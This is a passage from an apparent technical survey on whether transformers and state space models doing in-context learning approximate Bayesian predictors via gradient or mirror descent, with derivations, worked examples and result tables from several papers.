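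If the quantity also shrinks by a factor a before each random step, the filter multiplies its estimate by a before correcting it. This multiplication resembles weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training update, but it isn't a gradient step on the measurement error. The gains don't depend on the measurements, so if the variances are known, a network could store the gains in its weights and look them up by position.

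### Why one step size fails in several dimensions

With d weights and an input vector at each position, the exact online update for linear regression is

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{i\le t} x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} x_t\,(y_t - x_t\cdot m_{t-1}).$$

A plain gradient step moves the estimate along x_t. The Bayesian update first multiplies x_t by a matrix, which usually changes the direction of the step. When the direction changes, no scalar step size can make the gradient step match the Bayesian update.

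Let λ = 1, and let the first example have x = (1, 0) and y = 2. The posterior mean becomes (1, 0). The second example has x = (1, 1) and y = 3, but the current estimate predicts 1, an error of 2. A gradient step would raise both weights by the same amount. The posterior mean moves by (0.4, 0.8) instead, because the first example has already reduced the uncertainty about the first weight, so the second weight probably accounts for more of the error. To make this update at each step, the predictor has to store a d × d matrix as well as its d weights. This matrix is the same inverse that made exact regression take so much computation for a shallow network.

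### A token that depends on one earlier position

The problems so far have posterior means that are cheap to write down. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, study one that doesn't. Each new token depends on just one of the m tokens before it. A hidden random choice selects position j back with probability w_j, and a table p(b | a) then gives the probability of symbol b following symbol a:

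$$P(y_t = b \mid \text{past}, w) = \sum_{j=1}^m w_j\, p(b \mid y_{t-j}).$$

The table is the same for every sequence, so a model can store it in its weights. The mixture weights w differ from sequence to sequence and have a uniform prior over all sets of m non-negative numbers that sum to 1. They define the task, and the model has to infer them from the sequence.

Since the prediction is linear in w, the Bayesian predictor needs only the posterior mean of w. But the likelihood is a product with one factor for each token, and every factor is a sum over m possible sources. For m = 4 and the shortest sequences in the paper, 64 tokens, expanding the product gives 4⁶⁰ terms, more than 10³⁶. The posterior mean therefore has no usable closed form, and D'Angelo and Flammarion estimate it by random sampling. They call it intractable, which is slightly too strong, because many of the terms contain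 the same powers of the weights and a program could group them into only 39,711 terms. For the longest sequences in the paper, 1,984 tokens, even the grouped sum has over a billion terms, and a three-layer network can't evaluate a sum anywhere near that size.

Gradient descent needs some adjustment here too, because an ordinary step can make a probability negative. Mirror descent, in the version suited to probabilities, multiplies each weight by an exponential and rescales the results to sum to 1:

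$$w_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_j\, e^{\eta g_j}}{\sum_h w_h\, e^{\eta g_h}}.$$

Here g is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so the step moves toward higher likelihood. One step from equal weights 1/m gives softmax(ηg), where softmax exponentiates each number in a list and rescales the results to sum to 1.

At equal weights, the gradient has a simple meaning. For each token, calculate the probability that it came from position j back, treating all m positions as equally likely beforehand:

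$$r_t(j) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{t-j})}{\sum_h p(y_t \mid y_{t-h})}.$$

Statisticians call this the responsibility of position j. The gradient component g_j is m times the sum of position j's responsibilities over the sequence. If m = 2 and a token has probability 0.6 given the previous token and 0.2 given the one before that, the responsibilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The token therefore adds 1.5 to g₁ and 0.5 to g₂.

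### Matching the step to the posterior mean

D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that one step of mirror descent agrees with the posterior mean to first order when the evidence is weak. They replace the log-likelihood by its linear approximation at equal weights, which makes the posterior density proportional to e^(g·w), and expand both answers around g = 0. For the mirror step,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\eta g)_j \approx \frac{1}{m} + \frac{\eta}{m}\,(g_j - \bar g),$$

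where ḡ is the average of the m components. For the posterior mean, the first-order change is the covariance matrix of the prior times g. Under the uniform prior, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w_j] \approx \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{m(m+1)}\,(g_j - \bar g).$$

The two expressions are equal when η = 1/(m + 1).

The step size thus reflects the prior, much as λ did for measurements of a constant. The uniform prior is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters act like imaginary counts of how often each position was the source. If the counts add up to α₀, the same calculation started from the prior mean gives η = 1/(α₀ + 1), so a more concentrated prior gives a smaller step. The step size can be a single number because a Dirichlet prior's covariance has the same form as the softmax derivative. A prior in which some weights tended to rise and fall together would generally need a matrix instead.

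An ordinary gradient step of size 1/(m(m + 1)), adjusted to keep the weights summing to 1, has the same first-order expansion, so the theorem isn't specific to mirror descent. This step is exact after one informative token, because the likelihood of one token is linear in w. Mirror descent has the advantage once the evidence builds up, because its weights always remain probabilities.

Mirror descent can also be exact for any amount of evidence in a related problem, where every token in a sequence comes from the same position instead of a newly chosen one. There are then only m tasks. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales. This is exactly one mirror step of size 1 on the average log-likelihood of the tasks, and a second step would count the evidence twice.

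### Two positions, worked through

With m = 2, only the gradient difference g₁ − g₂ matters, and η = 1/3. The table gives three values for w₁, assuming each token has probability 0.6 under one position and 0.2 under the other. The exact posterior mean uses the true likelihood instead of the linear approximation. The last column gives the maximum-likelihood answer, which fits the sequence best and ignores the prior.

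| Tokens favouring position 1 | Gradient difference | One mirror step | Posterior mean, linearised | Posterior mean, exact | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.583 | 0.582 | 0.583 | 1.000 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 0.791 | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.900 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 0.966 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 1.000 |

After one token, the mirror step is almost exact. After ten tokens that all agree, both the mirror step and the linearised posterior are overconfident, the mirror step more so. The true likelihood flattens out as w₁ rises, so each further token in favour of position 1 provides less evidence than the linear approximation implies.

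The gradient difference alone doesn't determine the exact posterior mean. If 55 of 100 tokens favour position 1, the difference is 10, as in the ten-token case, but the exact posterior mean is about 0.60 rather than 0.875. A mirror step would need a size of about 0.04 to reach it, compared with 0.19 for ten tokens.

D'Angelo and Flammarion use optimisation theory to reach the same conclusion about scaling. They bound the curvature of the loss at equal weights by m² times the number of tokens, which implies that a safe step size shrinks in proportion to 1/T for a sequence of length T. This rule keeps the step stable but doesn't make the answer Bayesian.

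For long sequences, D'Angelo and Flammarion find that a few mirror steps come close to the Bayesian predictor, while running to convergence gives the maximum-likelihood answer, which is worse. In the middle row of the table, for example, three steps of size 0.1 take w₁ to 0.719, very near the exact 0.714, and further steps move it towards 0.9. Early stopping had the same effect in regression. They propose that stopping early is roughly equivalent to adding an entropy term that keeps the weights close to uniform. They show that a suitable amount of this regularisation performs about as well as the Bayesian estimate, but the amount has to be chosen.

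### Trained transformers on the mixture task

D'Angelo and Flammarion construct three attention layers that carry out one mirror step. The first layer compares each token with the m tokens before it. Its attention scores are the logarithms of the table entries, so its softmax outputs the responsibilities. The second layer averages the responsibilities over the sequence. The third uses those averages, multiplied by a learned constant, as attention scores for the last m positions, and its softmax outputs the estimated weights. Because the second layer averages rather than sums, the step size shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

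They then trained transformers to see whether Adam would find this solution. The sequences used 5 symbols, values of m from 3 to 5, and lengths from 64 to 1,984 tokens. Each network had three layers with a single attention head and trained for 500,000 iterations on batches of 128 fresh sequences. One version was a standard attention-only transformer, and the other was a simplified design that keeps each layer's output separate, which makes the computation easier to read.

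Both versions matched the hand-built network and the one-step estimator in Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true next-token probabilities. They were close to the Bayesian predictor on short sequences but did worse than it on longer ones. Their attention patterns also resembled those of the hand-built network, and the first layer of the simplified network had learned an approximation of the table. Because these intermediate quantities agree too, the evidence for a gradient step is better than matching errors alone would provide.

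A five-layer network performed about as well as two mirror steps, averaged over three training runs. On long sequences some runs did slightly better than two steps. D'Angelo and Flammarion present this as a comparison of accuracy and don't claim that the network carries out two steps internally.

The networks matched one mirror step with a step size tuned separately for each length. The experiments don't test the theorem's step size, which is between 0.17 and 0.25 for these values of m, while the search for the best step size stopped at 0.1. Even the shortest sequences were probably too long for the weak-evidence limit.

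The training set-up also made a single step size easier to learn, because the loss covered only the last token of each sequence. D'Angelo and Flammarion explain that if the loss covered every position, as it normally does for language models, their network would have to use one compromise constant for all positions, because its position codes record only the distance between tokens. Computing the posterior mean of a constant raises the same difficulty, because the network needs t to calculate the step size 1/(t + λ).

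A network of limited depth came close to the Bayesian answer with a gradient method, and a deeper one came closer, as the hypothesis of Panwar and colleagues predicts. The hypothesis also requires that no other computation of the same size would do better. One alternative, which takes about the same work, is to treat the summed responsibilities as if they were counts and apply the add-one rule. This gives 0.583, 0.583 and 0.708 on the three rows of the table. The mirror step is nearer to the exact answer in both ten-token cases, which rules out this alternative but leaves many others.

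### When the noise is correlated

So far, each measurement has had independent noise. Suppose instead that someone measures a constant three times and the first two measurements share the same error, perhaps because they came from one miscalibrated instrument. Each error has variance 1. The average of the three measurements counts the shared error twice, so its error variance is (2² + 1²)/9 = 5/9. Under a flat prior, the posterior mean weights the pair as a single measurement and has error variance 1/2.

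Gradient descent on the summed squared error converges to the plain average and stays at 5/9 because the loss is wrong. The correct negative log-likelihood includes the shared error only once. It is quadratic in one unknown, so a single gradient step of the right size reaches the posterior mean.

In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang and Xing (2026) use examples of this kind to argue for a stronger conclusion, that selective state space models learn Bayesian filtering, whereas transformers that perform gradient descent can only minimise an average loss over the context. Selective state space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are an alternative to the transformer. They read a sequence from left to right and update a fixed-size internal state by a rule that depends on the input.

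Their example has a hidden signal that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step and receives fresh noise of variance 1. Each observation adds measurement noise whose correlation from one step to the next is ρ, close to 1. They claim that after k observations the trained state space model has excess error of at most c₁/k, while any predictor that minimises squared error as if the noise were independent has excess error of at least c₂/k. The ratio c₂/c₁ grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

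The assumption of independent noise determines the result, because the class of methods that performs worse is defined partly by that assumption. The class therefore excludes gradient methods that use the correct likelihood. The proof also uses the crucial factor 1/(1 − ρ²) without deriving it for this signal.

The choice of loss matters in Zhang and Xing's test case, where ρ = 0.95 and the measurement noise has variance 1. If the parameters are known and the context is long, the Bayesian predictor has a mean squared error of 1.0996 for the next observation. A Kalman filter that wrongly treats the measurement noise as independent has an error of about 1.28. Their formula for the gradient-descent transformer is the average of all past observations, and its error approaches 6.26 because the signal keeps changing and its distant past doesn't help predict the next observation. These gaps stay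 constant as the context grows, so they don't follow the theorem's 1/k pattern.

But multiplying the latest observation by 0.9 gives an error of 1.1000, almost the same as the Bayesian error. A model could find such a coefficient by using gradient descent to fit a least-squares prediction of each observation from the one before. This loss closes nearly the whole gap because it takes the order of the observations into account, even though it isn't the full likelihood.

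When the parameters are known, using the full likelihood would remove the remaining gap. The unknowns are then the past values of the signal and the noise, and their joint posterior is Gaussian. As in ridge regression, gradient descent on the negative log posterior therefore converges to the posterior mean, which here is the Kalman filter's estimate, though it may take many steps. If ρ is unknown, the Bayesian predictor averages over its possible values, so descending to a single best-fitting ρ no longer gives exactly the same prediction. The problem is then similar to that of the mixture weights.

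The positive case for state space models is even weaker. Zhang and Xing show that a state space model can reproduce the Kalman filter, although their rearranged formula omits a factor that is easy to restore. Their theorem on training assumes that the network can represent the optimum and that training finds it. Any architecture that meets both conditions reaches the Bayesian predictor, because that predictor minimizes the loss.

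In Zhang and Xing's main experiment, a one-layer state space model approached the Bayesian error on linear systems with four hidden dimensions, while a one-layer linear transformer levelled off above it. The models were similar in size, with about 4,200 and 4,100 parameters, but the transformer had no position codes, so it could make little use of the order of the observations. A second experiment used text generated from slowly changing hidden topics and gave a one-layer transformer position codes. Mamba remained accurate beyond 200 characters, while the transformer's accuracy peaked and then declined. Zhang and Xing also describe a test on correlated noise, the case their separation theorem concerns, but report no results for it.

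A state space architecture does not imply Bayesian filtering rather than gradient descent. In *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude that Mamba, a state space model, learns to emulate online gradient descent on this task.

### Transformers on sources with shared structure

If transformers could only average over the context, they should do badly whenever one part of a sequence depends on another less directly. *Learning Source Structure*, from October 2026, tests transformers on such sequences and compares them with the Bayesian predictor in bits. Most of its sources are Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one, and each sequence has new transition probabilities.

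In one family with 16 symbols, each symbol stands for a pair of hidden coordinates that evolve independently, and the assignment of symbols to pairs changes from sequence to sequence. A predictor that infers this assignment can learn two small transition tables instead of one large one. Regret is the extra loss per token compared with a predictor that knows the sequence's true probabilities. After 1,024 tokens, the regrets were as follows.

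| Predictor | Regret in bits per token |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that knows pairs exist | 0.038 |

The small networks did no better than a method that ignores the pairing, while the large ones nearly reached the optimum. This is consistent with capacity limiting how closely a network can approximate Bayesian inference. But the large networks also trained on four times as many sequences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

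In other tests, networks trained on unchanging sources were given sequences in which one or both transition tables were replaced after 256 tokens. The Bayesian predictor with the training prior assigns no probability to a change, so it keeps using all the old tokens. Its extra loss from two new tables should be exactly twice that from one. At 1,024 tokens, the predicted value was 0.345 bits and the measured value was 0.350. In Kalman filter terms, the network behaved as if the drift were zero, because it was zero in training. The doubling by itself is weak evidence, since any predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and in the same way would show it. The regret curves of the network and the Bayesian predictor also agreed closely before and after the change, which is less likely to happen by chance.

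Scrambling the symbol labels gave a similar result. A predictor that expects independent coordinates cannot fit the scrambled source, however long the sequence. For one setting, the calculated permanent loss was 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was 2.309 bits and the Bayesian predictor's was 2.299. The transformer was wrong in the same way as the Bayesian predictor and by nearly the same amount. This is more informative than a match on familiar data, where any good predictor must come close to the optimum.

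The networks could also pool evidence across contexts. In a family with 64 symbols, all transition rows derive from one unknown base distribution, so the tokens that follow one symbol help to predict what follows another. When a symbol appeared for the first time, eight-layer transformers were within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor at every setting tested. In the hardest setting, the transformer was 0.012 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor, while a predictor that used only token frequencies was 0.211 bits worse.

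The paper explains these results without gradient descent. A Bayesian prediction for such sources depends on the sequence only through certain summary statistics, such as counts of which symbol followed which. Attention can collect the counts, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, can learn the function that turns counts into a forecast. The tests can't distinguish this account from a gradient method that makes the same predictions, and the paper acknowledges that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior. For simple counts the two accounts coincide, since the add-one rule is also online gradient descent with a shrinking step.

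## Proofs about attention models with few layers

A single linear self-attention layer is simple enough that we can write down every function it can compute and find the one with the lowest expected loss. In the standard regression problem, that function is one step of gradient descent.

### How one layer computes one step

Each example enters the layer as a token (xᵢ, yᵢ), a list of d + 1 numbers. The new input comes last, as (x, 0), with a zero in place of the missing output. The layer multiplies each example's token by a key matrix and a value matrix to get its key and value, and multiplies the final token by a query matrix to get the query. An example's score is the dot product of its key with the query. The layer multiplies each example's value by its score and adds up the results.

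Von Oswald and colleagues showed that some choice of these matrices reproduces a gradient step. In the version given by Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, the key and query matrices keep the input and delete the output, so the score of example i is xᵢ·x. The value matrix deletes the input and multiplies the output by η, which leaves (0, ηyᵢ). The last entry of the sum is then

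$$\hat y = \eta\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The layer's output is the one-step prediction given earlier, with η in place of η/N. At w = 0, the gradient of half the summed squared error is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction w·x then equals the layer's output.

Suppose the examples are x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (1, 1) with y = 3, the new input is (2, 1), and η = 0.1. The scores are 2 and 3, and the layer outputs 0.1 × (2·2 + 3·3) = 1.3. Gradient descent first computes the weights (0.5, 0.3) and then the same prediction, 1.3. The attention layer never computes the weights, because it takes the dot product of each example with the new input before summing over the examples.

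### When a gradient step is the best the layer can do

The construction shows only that the layer can take a gradient step. Mahankali and colleagues prove that no other function the layer can compute has a lower expected loss. They assume that the inputs and weights come from standard Gaussian distributions, the noise is Gaussian, and every prompt has the same number of examples. The model has one attention head, no softmax and no feed-forward layer, and the loss covers only the prediction for the new input. Under these assumptions, every setting of the matrices that minimises the expected loss makes the layer compute the formula above, with one particular value of η.

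Minimising the expected loss means getting as close as possible to the Bayesian predictor. The layer can't match it exactly, because the Bayesian predictor uses a matrix inverse, while the layer's implied weight vector contains only sums of products of two entries from the same token.

Two symmetries then identify the closest match. The first is a change of sign. If the true weights and all the noise terms change sign, the new data are just as probable as the old, but every output and the posterior mean change sign. Products of two inputs, or of an output with itself, stay the same, so they carry no information about the posterior mean's sign and would only add error. That leaves products of an input with an output, which the layer can combine only as a fixed matrix times Σ yᵢxᵢ, and this is a preconditioned gradient step. The second symmetry is rotation. Rotating all the inputs and the weights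 together changes none of the distributions, so the best step size is the same in every direction and the matrix reduces to the single number η.

In this setting, the hypothesis of Panwar and colleagues is a theorem. The closest approximation to the Bayesian predictor within the model's capacity is a gradient step. But the model class contains few alternatives, because once the sign symmetry has removed the useless terms, every remaining function is a gradient step with some preconditioning matrix. The theorem doesn't compare gradient descent with other computations of similar size that a different architecture could perform.

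The layer closest to the Bayesian predictor can still be far from it. Mahankali and colleagues extend the theorem to nonlinear tasks, provided that rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the outputs leaves the distribution of tasks unchanged. Randomly weighted neural networks satisfy this condition. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss, with a different step size η. For example, suppose each task is f(x) = |a·x| or f(x) = −|a·x|, with a random vector a and a random sign. These tasks meet the condition, but no linear function helps to predict them, so the best step size is zero and the layer always predicts zero. A Bayesian predictor would identify the function from enough examples.

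### Unequal input variances

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the problem is no longer symmetric under rotation, and the best layer preconditions the gradient. Mahankali and colleagues prove this for inputs with covariance matrix Σ and weights with covariance Σ⁻¹. Rescaling the inputs to have equal variance in every direction does the same for the weights, which reduces the problem to the previous one. In the original coordinates, the best layer multiplies the gradient by Σ⁻¹. The assumption about the weights simplifies the proof but is restrictive, because it makes the weights small in the directions where the inputs are large.

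In *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove a similar theorem for weights with equal variance in every direction. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, give the best matrix for noisy data as well. If the input variance along an axis is h, the input variances add up to H over all axes, the weights have variance 1 and the noise has variance v, the best step size along that axis is

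$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\,h + H + v}.$$

With ten noiseless examples and input variances of 4 and 1, the step sizes are 1/49 and 1/16. The second is about 3 times the first, whereas with Σ⁻¹ alone it would be 4 times the first. The ratio approaches 4 as the prompt gets longer.

The layer still has some error on noiseless data because the matrix is fixed after training and can't adapt to each prompt's inputs.

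### The error of the best single step

For standard Gaussian inputs and weights, we can calculate the size of that error. Call the j-th entry of Σ yᵢxᵢ c. It contains the weight w being estimated, multiplied by the sum of n squared inputs. It also contains interference from the other d − 1 weights, because random inputs are never exactly orthogonal, and a contribution from the noise. One step estimates the weight as ηc, with expected squared error

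$$1 - 2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[w c] + \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2].$$

The middle expectation is n. In the last one, the weight itself contributes n² + 2n, each of the others contributes n, and the noise contributes nv, for a total of n(n + d + 1 + v). The error is smallest at

$$\eta = \frac{1}{n+d+1+v}, \qquad \text{where it equals} \quad \frac{d+1+v}{n+d+1+v}.$$

Wu and colleagues' formula gives the same two results when every input variance is 1. The error also equals the posterior variance of a constant after n measurements with noise variance d + 1 + v. In effect, one step of gradient descent treats the interference between weights as extra noise, whereas the Bayesian predictor uses the inputs to calculate and remove it.

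The table gives the error per weight for d = 8. Without noise, the Bayesian error is the fraction of directions that the examples leave undetermined. With v = 8, the noise has the same variance as w·x, and the Bayesian values come from an approximate eigenvalue distribution for XᵀX.

| Examples | One step, no noise | Bayes, no noise | One step, v = 8 | Bayes, v = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
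| 16 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

In the noiseless case, eight examples determine the weights exactly, but the single step would need 891 examples to reduce its error to 0.01. In the noisy case, the step is almost as good as the Bayesian predictor at four examples, but at 64 its error is about 1.7 times the Bayesian predictor's.

### Why a near-Bayesian guarantee also holds

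Wu and colleagues conclude that the same kind of layer achieves nearly Bayes-optimal error. Their theorem requires the variance of the signal w·x to be at most a constant multiple of the noise variance, so it doesn't apply to the noiseless columns of the table, which seem to contradict it. It also compares errors only up to constant factors.

We can see how much the condition does in the case of standard Gaussian inputs. The Bayesian error per weight is at least v/(n + v), so the ratio of the one-step error to the Bayesian error is always below

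$$1 + \frac{d+1}{v}.$$

The ratio approaches this limit as the prompt gets longer. For d = 8 and v = 8, the limit is 2.125, so the two errors shrink at the same rate and differ by a modest factor. If v falls to 0.8, the limit is 12.25, and the limit grows without bound as the noise vanishes. "Nearly optimal" therefore means that, with enough noise, the error after one step is at most a fixed multiple of the Bayesian error. Wu and colleagues note that the two estimators are different and call the attention layer a good "statistical shortcut" to the Bayesian one.

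They also bound the number of training tasks that SGD needs to find the best preconditioning matrix. When all d input variances are equal, the excess error from training on T tasks falls roughly as d²/T. When most of the variance lies in a few directions, the bound depends on an effective dimension that can be much smaller than d². But they train the d × d matrix directly, which makes the problem convex, so the bound doesn't cover the nonconvex problem of training the key, query and value matrices separately.

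Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) prove in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that gradient flow on the separate matrices reaches the global minimum, given unlimited training tasks. Training can therefore reach the optimum described by the optimality theorems, at least for this one layer.

### Prompts longer or shorter than in training

The best step size depends on n, and a trained layer keeps the step size of its training prompts. Consider a layer that averages over the examples instead of summing, as in the model of Wu and colleagues. If it trained on prompts of n examples, it multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ by g = n/(n + d + 1 + v). On a prompt of m examples, the error per weight is then

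$$1 - 2g + g^2\,\frac{m+d+1+v}{m}.$$

With d = 8, no noise and training prompts of 16 examples, g is 0.64. On a prompt of 64 examples, the layer's error is 0.19, compared with 0.12 for a layer trained at that length. As the prompt grows, the first layer's error levels off at 0.13, because the layer still shrinks its estimate to 64% of the right size. On a prompt of four examples, its error is 1.05, which is worse than ignoring the examples. A layer that sums has a lower error of 0.76 on the four-example prompt, but its error on the 64-example prompt is 3.36.

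Wu and colleagues calculate how much worse the layer does on short prompts when the input variance differs across directions, still assuming enough noise. If the variance in the i-th direction falls off as 1/i², the layer's error is about √(n/m) times the Bayesian error. If the variance halves from each direction to the next, the factor is only about (log n)/(log m). The Bayesian predictor doesn't have this problem because its formula uses the examples actually present, and the same penalty works at every length.

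### A prior mean other than zero

So far the task weights have had prior mean zero, and the attention layer's gradient step has also started from zero. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, study tasks whose weights vary around a shared mean b. A gradient method should then start from b rather than zero.

A linear attention layer can't simply add b·x to its prediction. Every term it computes is a sum over the examples, so it can recover the shared part only indirectly, for instance by averaging (b·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x) over the prompt. That average is right in expectation for inputs of unit variance, but it fluctuates from prompt to prompt. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that, for such inputs, the best attention layer has an expected squared error at least

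$$\frac{2}{3(n+1)}\,\|b\|^2$$

above that of the best model that also has a feed-forward layer. The penalty grows with the size of the shared mean and shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

The feed-forward layer in their model is linear. It processes each token separately, so it can compute b·x from the new input and add it to the prediction. It can also subtract b·xᵢ from each output that the attention layer passes on. The result is

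$$\hat y = b\cdot x + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - b\cdot x_i)\,(x_i^\top \Gamma\, x),$$

which is one gradient step from b with preconditioning matrix Γ. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that the best model in the larger class computes exactly this function, as long as inputs and weights vary in at least two directions. Its error doesn't depend on b, and with enough noise it matches the Bayesian error up to constant factors. So the added capacity improves the gradient step, by giving it the right starting point, without replacing it with another algorithm.

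They then trained GPT-2-style transformers with six layers on noiseless prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions. With a prior mean of zero, the loss was 0.003 with feed-forward layers and 0.024 without them. With a prior mean of 10 for every weight, it was 0.013 with them and 8.871 without. Predicting b·x and ignoring the examples would give a loss of 20. A single linear attention layer would do worse than this, since its loss is at least 32.5 by the theorem. Six attention layers without feed-forward layers did much better than a single layer but remained far from the Bayesian error of zero.

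### What more layers add

Stacked attention layers can take several gradient steps if each one updates the data for the next. Von Oswald and colleagues observe that changing the weights of a linear model has the same effect on the loss as changing the targets. After a step, each example's token can therefore hold the residual yᵢ − w·xᵢ, the part of the target that the model doesn't yet predict. The next layer applies the same operation to these residuals. Meanwhile, the new input's token accumulates the prediction with its sign reversed, and the final readout corrects the sign.

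Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, calculate how much these extra steps reduce the error when the number of examples and the number of weights are both large. Let α be the number of examples per weight. For noiseless data with equal variances, the error per weight is 1/(1 + α) with one layer. (The paper prints the square of this, but its formula for the loss gives the unsquared value, which matches the one-step error above.) With unlimited layers, the error falls to the Bayesian error, which is 1 − α if there are fewer examples than weights and zero otherwise.

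At two examples per weight, with the same step size in every layer, their formula gives an error of 0.33 for one layer, 0.19 for two and 0.12 for three. With two layers, unequal steps of 0.45 and 1.26 lower the error on the averaged loss to 0.14. In the analysis by Bordelon and colleagues, layers that start exactly equal stay equal during training, so they don't reach this lower error. But this equality is unstable here, because lengthening one step and shortening the other by the same small amount always lowers the loss.

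With very long prompts, even one layer reaches zero error on this task. The same holds when input variances differ across directions but stay the same in every prompt, because the trained weights can store the right preconditioning matrix. Bordelon and colleagues show that this solution is brittle to changes in the variances. If the variance in some direction triples after training, each layer overshoots and multiplies the remaining error in the weight for that direction by −2, so a deeper network does worse.

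Depth helps at any prompt length if the directions of high variance change from prompt to prompt. No fixed matrix for rescaling the gradient suits every prompt, and the trained model uses plain gradient descent with a single step size. Suppose the input variances are 4 and 1 along two axes that rotate randomly between prompts. With unlimited noiseless examples, the Bayesian error is zero. The best single step reduces the prediction error from 5 to 0.55, and two equal steps reduce it to 0.24. When the variances follow a power law, the error that remains with unlimited examples falls as a power of the number of layers.

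In this theory, adding layers brings gradient descent closer to the Bayesian predictor, as the capacity hypothesis predicts. But we can't use the theory to test whether gradient descent is the best use of those layers, because every layer of the simplified model is a gradient step by construction. Ahn and colleagues come closer to testing this, but their conclusions, as Mahankali and colleagues summarise them, are weaker for deeper networks. For two layers on data with equal variances, two preconditioned steps are the global optimum only among networks whose value matrices have a restricted form. For more layers, the results concern critical points of the loss, where its gradient vanishes or comes arbitrarily close to zero, and these need not be minima.

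With fewer restrictions on the matrices, one of these critical points corresponds to GD++, von Oswald and colleagues' name for gradient descent with their curvature correction. In GD++, each layer changes the inputs as well as the residuals. For example, a layer can shrink the inputs so that an eigenvalue s of XᵀX becomes s(1 − 0.1s)². Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 then become 1.44 and 0.81, and the next gradient step works better because they are closer to equal. A one-layer model gains nothing from this operation because it has no next step. The proof that a plain gradient step is optimal for one layer therefore gives little reason to expect plain gradient descent from a deeper network.

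### Logistic regression with softmax attention

The proofs so far remove the softmax from attention. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, study a classification problem in which the softmax is useful. Each label y is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden plane the input lies. The task is the direction θ perpendicular to that plane. Their loss on a prompt is the average of exp(−yᵢ θ·xᵢ), which behaves much like the usual logistic loss.

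The gradient of this loss is minus the average of yᵢxᵢ exp(−yᵢ θ·xᵢ). Dividing by the loss turns the exponentials into weights that sum to 1, and these are exactly the weights a softmax produces from the scores −yᵢ θ·xᵢ. A softmax attention layer that holds the current θ in an extra token can therefore compute

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - a\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)},$$

where a is the step size. This is normalised gradient descent, and L layers compute L steps of it without any approximation. Examples that the current θ gets badly wrong receive the most weight.

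Zhang and Cao also prove that training can find such a layer. They train one layer to imitate a single step of ordinary gradient descent, but it learns the normalised version because softmax attention can't output the unnormalised gradient. Applying the trained layer repeatedly then solves the classification problem, even for many input distributions that differ from the training distribution. Here the training target is itself a gradient step, whereas in the regression theorems the gradient step came from minimising prediction error alone.

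As the number of layers grows, the direction of θ converges to the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. Zhang and Cao don't compare this with the Bayesian predictor, and the two can differ. If the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 1) are both labelled +1, for example, we can infer only that θ points between 0° and 90°. If all directions were equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian classifier's dividing line is perpendicular to the 45° direction. The maximum-margin direction is 71.6°, because it depends on the lengths of the inputs, which carry no information about θ here.

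Starting from θ = 0, the first normalised step points at 18.4°. With small steps, the direction later passes through 45° on its way to 71.6°. Stopping at 45° would therefore give the Bayesian classifier, and further layers would move the direction away from it. The disagreement matters less with more examples, since both methods approach the true direction. Zhang and Cao bound the error of a deep enough network by roughly d/n, which matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

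## Experiments that compare trained transformers with a known posterior

Standard transformers use softmax attention and feed-forward networks, often across a dozen or more layers, so they are too complicated for proofs like those above. Researchers instead run experiments that compare the transformers' predictions with the exact Bayesian predictions and with those of gradient descent.

### Two measures of agreement

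Akyürek and colleagues measure agreement between a transformer and another method in two ways. The first, squared prediction difference, is the squared gap between their predictions when both receive the same examples and new input, averaged over many prompts. The second compares weights. A transformer doesn't output a weight vector, but one can hold the examples fixed, collect its predictions at many new inputs, and fit a linear function to them. The fitted coefficients are the implied weights, and the measure is their squared distance from the other method's weights.

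For two linear predictors and standard Gaussian inputs, both measures give the same number. They differ when the transformer's prediction f(x) is not linear in the new input. If w₁ is the implied weight vector, w₂ the other method's weight vector, and r(x) the part of f(x) that the linear fit leaves out, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-w_2\cdot x)^2\big] = \|w_1-w_2\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)^2\big].$$

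The weight measure misses the last term, so a small weight difference is convincing only alongside a small prediction difference.

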